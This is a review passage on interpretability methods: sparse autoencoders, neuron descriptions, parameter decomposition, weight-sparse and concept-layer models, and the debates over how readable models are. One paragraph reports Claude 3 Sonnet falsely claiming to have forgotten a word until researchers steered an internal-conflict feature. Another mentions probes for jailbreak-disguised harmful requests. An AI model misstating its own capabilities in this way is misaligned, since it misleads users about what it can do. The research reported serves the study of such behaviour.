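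*AxBench*, a benchmark from a Stanford group, tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. It scored methods for detecting a concept in a text on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SAE entries averaged about 0.70, while the difference between the average activation with and without the concept scored about 0.94. The benchmark also tested how well methods could make the model write about a concept while still answering sensibly. Prompting scored about 0.89 out of 2 and SAEs about 0.17. The concepts came from labels of SAE entries, which should have favoured the SAEs if the labels were accurate.

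Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs in March 2025. The team tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks that the training examples didn't contain. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on these. A single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data, and a combination of about 20 fitted it but did clearly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activation, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Its later vision statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, advises starting with prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and adding more complicated methods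 only when these fail.

### Finding what nobody looked for

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Researchers can train a probe only if they know what to look for and have examples of it. Peng, Movva and coauthors made this argument in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

Templeton and colleagues gave an earlier example of such a discovery. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have forgotten it. An entry for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they raised this entry to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. The team hadn't expected that concept to be involved, so they would have had no reason to train a probe for it.

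*HypotheSAEs*, by Movva, Peng and coauthors (2025), trains an SAE on representations of texts such as news headlines, finds the entries that predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model turn them into hypotheses in plain words. On real datasets, this produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods. This is good evidence that SAEs can suggest patterns in data, but it doesn't test whether they reveal how a model computes its answers.

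Feature dictionaries also have limits as tools for discovery. Kantamneni and coauthors used SAEs to find wrong labels and misleading patterns in their datasets, then found that simpler methods could find them too. Searching a dictionary also can't show that a concept is absent from the model, since a concept without an entry may still be there, as with the London boroughs missing from the dictionary.

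Others dispute the steering results. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the entries that respond to a concept in the input are often different from those that make the model produce it. Choosing entries by their effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times better and brought it close to methods trained on labelled examples. By June 2026, a direct reply to *AxBench* had also appeared, titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*. Low scores may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of entries, which is itself a drawback of using a dictionary with unreliable labels.

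Training an SAE also takes a lot of compute. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release, for models with at most 27 billion weights, used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Templeton and colleagues say this training happens only once, after which finding a relevant entry takes only a few prompts. Training an SAE therefore makes sense if many people will use it for many questions, but much less sense if someone needs a detector for one known concept.

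### SAEs in 2026

SAEs are now one tool among several. Goodfire shut down its public SAE demo and API in February 2026, according to a note on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Academic researchers still use published dictionaries for particular questions. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), for example, uses them to examine how multilingual models commit to the language of their answer.

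The Qwen team uses SAEs as a development tool. When a model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into an English answer, the team ranked the active entries, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, which stopped the mixing. *Qwen-Scope* also describes comparing benchmarks by the entries they activate, classifying toxic text in several languages, and adding a training penalty on language entries to reduce such mixing. Most of these uses need only a few good entries, so they don't depend on how complete the dictionary is.

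Labelling remains a weak point, because most labels describe only what an entry's strongest examples have in common. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe an entry from its direction, without example texts. Descriptions from their best model, based on Gemma 3 27B, matched the existing labels for 52% of ordinary test entries from an early layer, but only 27% from a late one. The existing labels can be wrong, so these figures don't measure accuracy. The method avoids running a large body of text through the model for every new dictionary, and after a little extra training it can also describe entries from other models' SAEs.

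## Are neurons readable as they are?

Researchers turned to feature dictionaries partly because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2023, an automated method could explain fewer than 2% of the neurons in a small language model. By late 2026, researchers at Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in a much larger model have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The methods have improved, but the two figures are also based on different standards. The newer work is good evidence that a neuron's strongest activations usually have a short description, but much weaker evidence that a list of such descriptions would explain what a model does.

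### The first automated descriptions

In 2023, an OpenAI team had GPT-4 describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote a short description based on texts marked with the neuron's activations. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at every token of other texts. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

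Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. That measure required a correlation of at least 0.7, at which the guesses account for about half the variance. It also mixed random texts with texts chosen because they activated the neuron strongly. On random texts alone, only 0.2% of neurons reached 0.7. In the same year, a rater at Anthropic scored neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

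Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, got much better descriptions in 2024. It generated several candidate descriptions for each neuron, kept the one that best predicted the neuron's real activations, and trained a smaller model to write descriptions using the ones it kept. By the lab's own scoring, the descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B were about as good as those written by human experts.

The system described positive and negative activations separately, which matters for most current models. In Llama and Qwen, a neuron has two lists of input weights, g and u, and computes

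a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. If g · x is 4, the activation is about 12 when u · x is 3 and about −12 when u · x is −3. The neuron can therefore push strongly in either of two opposite directions, which researchers call its poles, and each pole may need its own description.

Transluce later tested whether neurons are also good units for tracing a computation. It used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to an output, and found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model followed a phrase such as "the keys to the cabinet" with a singular or plural verb. On questions like the one about Dallas, small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. Researchers can trace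 circuits this way without training a dictionary.

### The cat and car neuron

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons because they misread the evidence from InceptionV1, an image model. It contained a well-known neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had studied such neurons partly by using an optimiser to generate the image that activated them most.

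Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese summary of the essay, attributes the error to the training photos, which included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the drawings. Cammarata improved the drawing method, looked at both poles, and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. Fox faces, flames and fireboat water jets also activate it, while wheels, balls and round faces make its activation negative.

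Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In it, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says no later layer recovers it. According to Leiphone, the new interpretation is that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which helps the network recognise both dogs and cars.

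Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. When Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had neurons for specific cars.

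Cammarata tested superposition more directly by cutting one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons with superposition, each of the ten should have responded to several unrelated things. Leiphone reports that all ten were readable but broader than before. One, for example, responded to curves and rings, combining the roles of about ten earlier neurons that each detected curves at a particular angle.

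That result is less decisive than it looks, because the superposition hypothesis doesn't clearly predict that features would be jumbled in this layer. In the toy networks of 2022, features overlapped only when they were rarely active, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. A harder test would squeeze a layer that handles rare features, such as the names of obscure people in a language model.

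### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it responds to in small steps, each building on the last. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron responded to unrelated things.

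Under superposition, knowing one thing a neuron responds to doesn't help researchers find the others. But if Cammarata is right, the others are nearby, and researchers can find them by following the neuron through training.

However, a chain of associations can connect almost any two concepts. In Leiphone's example, a neuron first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to other things found in the fields where they grow, and eventually to dogs. Cammarata watched neurons develop during training, including the least readable ones available, which is better evidence than a path invented afterwards. A convincing test would also check how often people find an equally plausible path between two concepts picked at random.

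Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, models could still use superposition elsewhere. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Suppose a model has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the directions are perpendicular and there are only as many features as dimensions.

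Even if neurons are readable, the residual stream may be in superposition, as Linsefors expects. Researchers could then read neurons directly but might still need a dictionary for the residual stream.

### Goodfire's measurements

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one thing, often with minor extensions of the same theme. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. Cammarata had removed the overall score, but restored a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

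In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a more detailed study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They tested three claims about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights: that only a few neurons matter on any one token, that each neuron has few functions, and that a short description can predict when a neuron fires.

The evidence for the first claim is the ablation described earlier, in which dropping the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

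To count a neuron's functions, the team looked at which earlier neurons drive it and how later parts of the model use its output. They grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by circuit avoids counting a neuron as mixed just because the texts that activate it look different. For instance, the Llama neuron that promotes "John" after both a password cracker and a Gospel does much the same thing in both cases.

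AI agents produced the descriptions by running experiments on each neuron. A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text. In another test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, replacing its ablated activations with the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that the test could have undone. Models could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

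Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if people believe that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Goodfire has also discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman and others publicly praised the essay. These interests make tests by outsiders more valuable, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

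### How demanding were the tests?

Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with Colorado. Even the description "places in the American West" would separate Colorado passages from random ones quite well. Passages about Utah or Denver's basketball team would test whether the description is precise. The label "stop" that Gao and colleagues discussed was similarly too broad.

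An accuracy of 95% would also be too low for finding rare activations. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so only about 2% of its flags would be right.

The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, because the simulated activations have to be about right at each token. But the 73% is a share of a ceiling rather than of all the damage, and it applies only to high activations. The texts written to activate a neuron are probably the best evidence that the descriptions capture something real, since they produced a stronger response than any example in the corpus. Like the 73%, though, they provide little evidence about what the neuron does when it is weakly active.

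The choice of texts could matter as much as the choice of test. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people need interpretability most when a model is in an unfamiliar situation. The post suggests repeating the experiments on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

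### What weak activations carry

Cammarata found that weak activations often extend a neuron's main theme. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Some weak activations looked unrelated to the theme because the analysis tool used only the preceding text. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, often fired because the next word was "boat".

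Activations that are weak individually can still matter together. Goodfire's ablation kept 320 expert neurons in each layer and dropped 3,776. Suppose the kept neurons all had activations of 1 and the dropped ones 0.1, and all their output vectors had length 1 and pointed in unrelated directions. The kept neurons would add up to a vector of length √320 ≈ 18, and the dropped ones to one of length 0.1 × √3,776 ≈ 6, a third as long. If the dropped neurons' output vectors all pointed in the same direction, their total would have length 0.1 × 3,776 ≈ 378.

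The small rise in loss suggests that weak activations don't usually add up to much on ordinary text. But a rise of 2.9% isn't necessarily a small loss of ability. Bushnaq made this point about SAEs, noting that an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is a lot worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Suppose that Qwen's loss is 2.00, so that the ablation raises it to 2.058. The compute recovered then depends on the loss curve:

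| Lowest possible loss | Exponent of the loss curve | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 0.05 | 3% |
| 1.50 | 0.05 | 11% |
| 1.70 | 0.15 | 31% |
| 1.50 | 0.15 | 48% |

An exponent of 0.15 is close to that of the Chinchilla scaling curves, which Bushnaq used for the SAE estimates. So the ablated model might be as good as one trained with half the compute, or only as good as one trained with a few per cent of it. Even the lower figures compare well with the 10% recovered by the GPT-4 SAE, because that SAE replaced a single layer, while Goodfire's ablation affected expert neurons throughout the model. But the 320 neurons kept their exact activations. A readable substitute would have to predict those activations from descriptions, which would probably reduce performance further.

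An average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues discuss using "double-negative" activations to restore reasoning. In these, both factors in the neuron's formula are negative, so their product is positive. They are usually small because SiLU never goes below about −0.28, but some apparently matter more for reasoning than their size suggests.

The sparsity result also varies between models. The forum author inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four model families without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. However, the number of neurons needed per token rose from roughly 14,000 to 290,000, based on the models' dimensions, so a reader would have more neurons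 to consider in the larger model.

### From neurons to behaviour

Several researchers objected that the essay promised too much, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

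Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata replied to the critics that some people had taken the claims too far, that the news was not of a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

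Potts's word "hunch" was a fair description of the essay's thesis in October, when the essay itself called it a working hypothesis. The November study provided measurements for part of the thesis, but only in one model. Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, but the detailed evidence comes from a model about 80 times smaller.

Hilton's objection is harder to answer. The 0.01% is a judgement, rather than a measurement, of how much of the model's computation researchers understand. It doesn't contradict Goodfire's 90%, which is the share of neurons whose role someone can describe. Knowing that one neuron detects Colorado and another promotes the names of capitals doesn't show how the model answers "Denver", because the answer also depends on the connections between neurons and on the attention heads. Even without the weak neurons, an explanation would have to cover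 the combined effect of 12,800 neurons on every token, 320 in each of Qwen's 40 layers.

Neuron descriptions are still a useful starting point for tracing circuits. Unlike SAE entries, neurons are parts of the model itself, so a circuit made of them doesn't leave out what an SAE fails to reconstruct. The Transluce results show that such circuits can be small for simple tasks.

A stricter test would replace the activations of all the neurons at once with values predicted from their descriptions, then measure the loss. Goodfire's 73% is for ablating and restoring one neuron, so it is weak evidence of how errors in thousands of neurons would combine. Gao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on SAE entries in GPT-2, and the resulting model was far worse than the original. Neurons might do better because their descriptions have improved so much, but the result would also depend on the 2–4% of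 poles that nobody understands yet. If that share were the same in K3, which has 250 million neurons, 10 to 20 million poles would not be understood.

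## Can a model's weights be made readable?

Describing neurons one by one leaves out the weights that connect them. In an ordinary model, a single weight means little because it takes part in many unrelated computations. Some researchers therefore split the weights of a trained model into simpler pieces, while others train new models under constraints that keep them readable. Both approaches produce parts that people can understand, but so far only in small models or in small parts of larger ones.

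### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It approximates each weight matrix W by a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one matrix with a read direction v and a write direction u. Given an activation x, the piece outputs u multiplied by the number v · x. For example, a piece might respond to words for women and raise the score of "her". Each of ROME's edits, described earlier, adds one such piece to a matrix.

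There are countless ways to write a matrix as such a sum. VPD searches for one in which only a few pieces matter on any token. A separate network estimates an importance value g between 0 and 1 for each piece at each token. If g is 0, removing some or all of the piece should not change the model's output, and if g is 1, the whole piece has to stay.

To test these values, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask

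m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value, so the piece may stay, disappear or weaken. The model should give nearly the same probabilities for every choice of r. Nobody can try every choice, so VPD tries some at random and uses a search procedure to find others that do as much damage as possible.

Training adjusts the pieces and the importance network together to minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

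- the change in the model's output under random masks
- the change in its output under the most damaging masks found
- the total of the importance values, so that few pieces count as necessary
- an extra penalty on pieces that are often important, so that one piece needed half the time costs more than two pieces each needed a quarter of the time
- the difference between W and the sum of its pieces

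The penalty on frequent use is there because some pieces had two unrelated functions, one when the activation pointed along v and another when it pointed in the opposite direction. This resembles the two poles of a neuron.

Most of these ideas come from two methods published in 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). SPD reduced the computation needed by using rank-one pieces and random masks, but it was tested mainly on toy models. VPD adds the search for damaging masks and the penalty on frequent use.

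### Why unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination

A meaningless decomposition can pass the easier test of removing all the unimportant components at once and checking that the model still works. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a made-up example. Each training text gets its own component, which makes the network produce the right output for that text and is assigned importance 1 on that text and 0 on all others. One last component makes up the difference between the sum of these components and the original weights.

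This decomposition reproduces the model's output on every training text, using one component at a time. But it is only a lookup table, and someone could build it without looking inside the model. VPD's stricter test rules it out. The component for one text is supposed to matter only for that text, so leaving it in on other texts should do no harm. But components invented separately would interfere with each other and ruin the output.

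The stricter test also detects pieces that cancel out. If one piece raises the score of "her" by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD counts both as important.

A decomposition that passes would let researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces accounts for the output on text A and another set for the output on text B, a model containing both sets should work on both. Researchers could in principle keep merging explanations until they covered the whole model.

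Requiring complete robustness would be unreasonable, however. In a model with superposition, inactive circuits each add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add either 0.1 or −0.1 at random. The total typically has a magnitude of about 1, but a search that removed all the negative contributions could raise it to about 5. When evaluating a decomposition, the team therefore makes the search use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so that it finds systematic faults rather than noise specific to one text. They don't know how much robustness a decomposition needs.

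### A four-layer model in 10,000 pieces

The team applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, splitting its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embedding. VPD used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces available, and 205 were important on an average token. The number in use hardly changed in runs with half to four times as many pieces available. Transcoders, in contrast, used most of whatever capacity they had, largely by splitting features into narrower ones.

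How well the decomposed model works depends on which pieces stay in:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 12% matters most for reading the model, because it was measured with only the roughly 205 pieces per token that VPD identifies as necessary. It is slightly better than the GPT-4 SAE's 10%, even though that SAE replaced a single layer and VPD decomposed nearly the whole model. The comparison is rough because the two models differ enormously in size and VPD's figures were read off the model's own training curve.

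VPD fails its own test if the search for damaging masks runs long enough. The team measured damage as KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Even a model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would score at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a lot, and it is unclear whether explanations based on this decomposition would combine as intended.

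The decomposition also relies on the importance network, which nobody has interpreted, so a reader can see which 205 pieces VPD rates as important but not why. The network's dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. By a rough count, training it took about twice as much compute as training the language model. It also uses the whole text, including later tokens, to rate the pieces at each token.

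### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces to study how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of pieces that would still produce "her" with everything else removed. Six pieces were enough, and with only those six the probability rose to 0.895. The six pieces form two paths. One uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other detects the verb "lost" and makes pronouns more likely.

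This explanation is short and plausible, but badly incomplete. While keeping the six pieces in place, the search found masks for the remaining pieces that lowered the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce "her", but they don't suppress other parts of the model that would predict something else. When the team required the set to withstand such a search, the set grew to 150 pieces, and the probability still fell to 0.443. The team didn't try to understand all 150 pieces.

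They suspect that the same problem affects much of the published work on circuits, where researchers usually remove everything outside a circuit in one fixed way. If so, many known circuits include the correct main path but leave out most of what the prediction depends on.

VPD can also decompose attention layers, which standard transcoders don't cover. In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece together make tokens attend to the tokens just before them, in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku did not explain how attention patterns form. VPD helps explain this, though only in a far smaller model.

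### How VPD compares with transcoders

The team replaced all four MLPs at once, using either VPD or transcoders. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained, like VPD, to match the model's final output. One set of these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

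However, those transcoders worked well only under their training conditions, in which each layer received the original model's activations. When each layer instead received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the transcoders raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition, which suggests that its pieces are closer to what the model computes.

VPD's results vary more between runs than those of standard single-layer transcoders. The team matched each piece with the most similar one from a run with a different random seed. The average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with 0.81 for the transcoders. The team thinks a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, so a finding about one VPD piece, like one about an SAE entry, needs checking in another run.

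### Editing emoticons by hand

If a piece's description is accurate, someone should be able to edit the piece and predict the result. The team picked a piece in the third layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. They left the read direction alone, so the edit should have had little effect on colons in ordinary sentences.

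The edit worked, but ordinary training can do better. The team also trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, to make the same change with as few side effects as possible. An adapter trained on 10 examples did better than the hand edit when the team measured side effects on nearby text, but not across the whole dataset. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The team also chose an easy case, since this model has several pieces that deal only with emoticons. Hand edits may be most useful when training examples are hard to get.

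### Tying the pieces to features

VPD is hard to scale partly because it evaluates pieces by the model's final output, which may be many layers away. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) proposed a method called ASPD, which evaluates each piece by the output of its own matrix. ASPD trains an encoder like an SAE's on the residual stream. Each feature the encoder finds switches one piece on or off, and so helps people interpret that piece.

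The comparison used one matrix from each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. A language model saw five examples, four of which activated the same piece, and had to pick out the one that didn't. In Qwen, it was right 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also removed the pieces most strongly linked to a chosen feature. With ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as specific to that feature as when they removed random pieces, while with VPD it was no more specific.

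ASPD drops the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because adding it had mixed or negative effects on these scores. But the scores measure whether pieces have clear meanings and specific effects. A decomposition could do well on them and still split one general mechanism into many narrow pieces, which VPD's requirement is meant to prevent. The two methods may be optimised for different things. The largest model that Cao and colleagues decomposed as a whole was GPT-2 small, whose 72 matrices they split into 442,368 pieces.

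### Forcing almost all weights to zero

Decomposition methods have to work with whatever structure ordinary training happens to produce. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the training instead. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually increased the share of zeros until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. (Mixture-of-experts models are not sparse in this sense, because nearly all their weights are nonzero.)

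The team measured readability with 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could before the loss reached 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They fixed each removed part at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss.

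The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections. Each node is a neuron or another single channel. In the first layer, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, which makes the model more likely to produce the matching mark there. These components have 41 connections in all, so they probably also do other things.

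Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than a single bracket among 10. The team confirmed that the model stops closing nested lists properly when they get long. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make the model add an extra closing bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way.

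Successful predictions like these are strong evidence for the explanation. But the team explained only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in such models, which was not possible in ordinary ones.

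### What sparse weights cost

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Better methods could reduce some of this, such as the compute wasted on neurons that become inactive during training. But Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will never be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones.

Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to read. But the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge. Even if only one in 1,000 of Kimi K3's weights were nonzero, it would have about 2.8 billion nonzero weights.

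Researchers have since trained larger models with milder sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models that predict steps in computer-checked proofs and have about 416 million weights each. At most 90% of those weights are zero, so even the sparsest model has about 42 million nonzero weights. This constraint is much weaker than the one that produced the clearest circuits.

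### Bridges to ordinary models

Because of these drawbacks, sparse models would be more useful if researchers could use them to explain ordinary ones. The OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" between them. A bridge is a pair of maps that translate the ordinary model's activations at one point into the sparse model's activations and back. Training penalises translation errors. It also runs hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and penalises differences between their output and the ordinary model's.

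To test the bridges, the team changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation-mark type from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The two models therefore represent some of the same information in ways the bridges can translate, but they could still compute it differently.

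A bridged model that covered everything a frontier model does would be far too expensive. Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow topic that matters for safety, such as deception or refusals.

### Steerling-8B's concept layer

The start-up Guide Labs keeps most of the transformer unchanged and makes only the last step readable. In February 2026 it released a model with 8.4 billion weights (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) described it as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. The model works by diffusion, starting from masked tokens and filling them in one block at a time.

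Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a concept layer between the transformer and the unembedding. In outline, it replaces the transformer's final vector with a sum:

h = Σ a_k e_k + Σ b_j f_j + r

Here the e_k are directions for about 33,000 named concepts, the f_j are directions for about 100,000 concepts that the model found during training, and r is a remainder. The coefficients a_k and b_j give each concept's strength. If W_y is the unembedding vector for token y, the token's score is

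h · W_y = Σ a_k (e_k · W_y) + Σ b_j (f_j · W_y) + r · W_y

The score is therefore exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. For example, a score of 6 for "espresso" might consist of 4 from the concept "coffee", 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Users can steer the model by changing a concept's strength.

The named concepts require labelled training text, which didn't exist at this scale, so Guide Labs built Atlas, a system that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into the 33,000 concepts. A model trained on the results then labelled more than a trillion tokens.

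The concept layer holds only 4% of Steerling's weights. Most of the rest are in a transformer that is no easier to read than any other, and which determines how strong each concept is. The concept layer can show that "coffee" raised the score of "espresso", but not how the transformer detected that the text was about coffee. For a question about Dallas, it might show "Austin" or "capital cities", but none of the steps that led to them.

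### What Guide Labs measured and what it claims

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, across a roughly 1,000-fold range of compute. They found that the layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The larger models also did better on the company's measures of interpretability. For instance, more of their predictions went through the concepts and less through the remainder.

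These results come from systematic experiments, but the company ran them and designed the interpretability measures itself. The measures apply to the concept layer, so a better score doesn't mean the transformer below it became easier to understand.

The company's chief executive, Adebayo (2024), makes stronger claims in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay updated in March 2026. According to the essay, suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs reduced those outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than further training on 10,000 labelled examples. The essay also claims that Guide Labs can trace any output to the training documents behind it. It doesn't describe how the company tested either claim.

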